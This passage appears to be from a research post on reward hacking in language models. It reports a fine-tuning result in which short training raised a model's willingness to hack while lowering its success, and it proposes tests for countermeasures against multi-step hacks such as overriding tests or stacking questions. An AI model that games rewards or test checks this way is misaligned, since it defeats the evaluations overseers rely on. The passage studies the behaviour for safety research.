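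However, fine-tuning made the model worse at carrying out the hack. When the prompt explicitly asked for one, the success rate fell from 27% to 8%. Success also fell in a control model trained on single-turn examples without hacks, so Taylor and colleagues attribute the drop to the single-turn format. Short training had made the model more willing to hack but less able to complete a long hack. A test that counted only successful hacks would have missed the increase in willingness.

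The same test works for the experiment with three limits. A model trained at 2,000 tokens could try the problems at 32,000, once with the ordinary prompt and once with an explicit request to hack. If it attempts the long hack more often than the untrained model does, it has learned something broader than the override. If it never attempts the hack without being asked but succeeds on request, it can do the hack but isn't inclined to, at least in that setting. Taylor and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning on short tasks might transfer differently.

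Countermeasures also need testing over longer rollouts, because one that stops the test override may not stop a hack whose early steps look harmless. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves multi-turn training to future work and suggests that hacking may be worse in that setting. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested its method in single-turn and multi-turn training, and the method appeared to work in both.

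Even so, that multi-turn experiment barely tested multi-step hacks. A second model scored each reply separately, and the rollout's reward was the average, so a trick could earn reward within a single reply. Some of the tricks, such as stacking several questions in one reply, were the same as in single-turn training. A stronger test would train with and without the countermeasure on problems where the only hack that works takes many steps, starting episodes partway through the hack if the model rarely finds it. The countermeasure would pass only if the model still completed honest solutions of similar length, because anything that shortens episodes would also stop the long hack.
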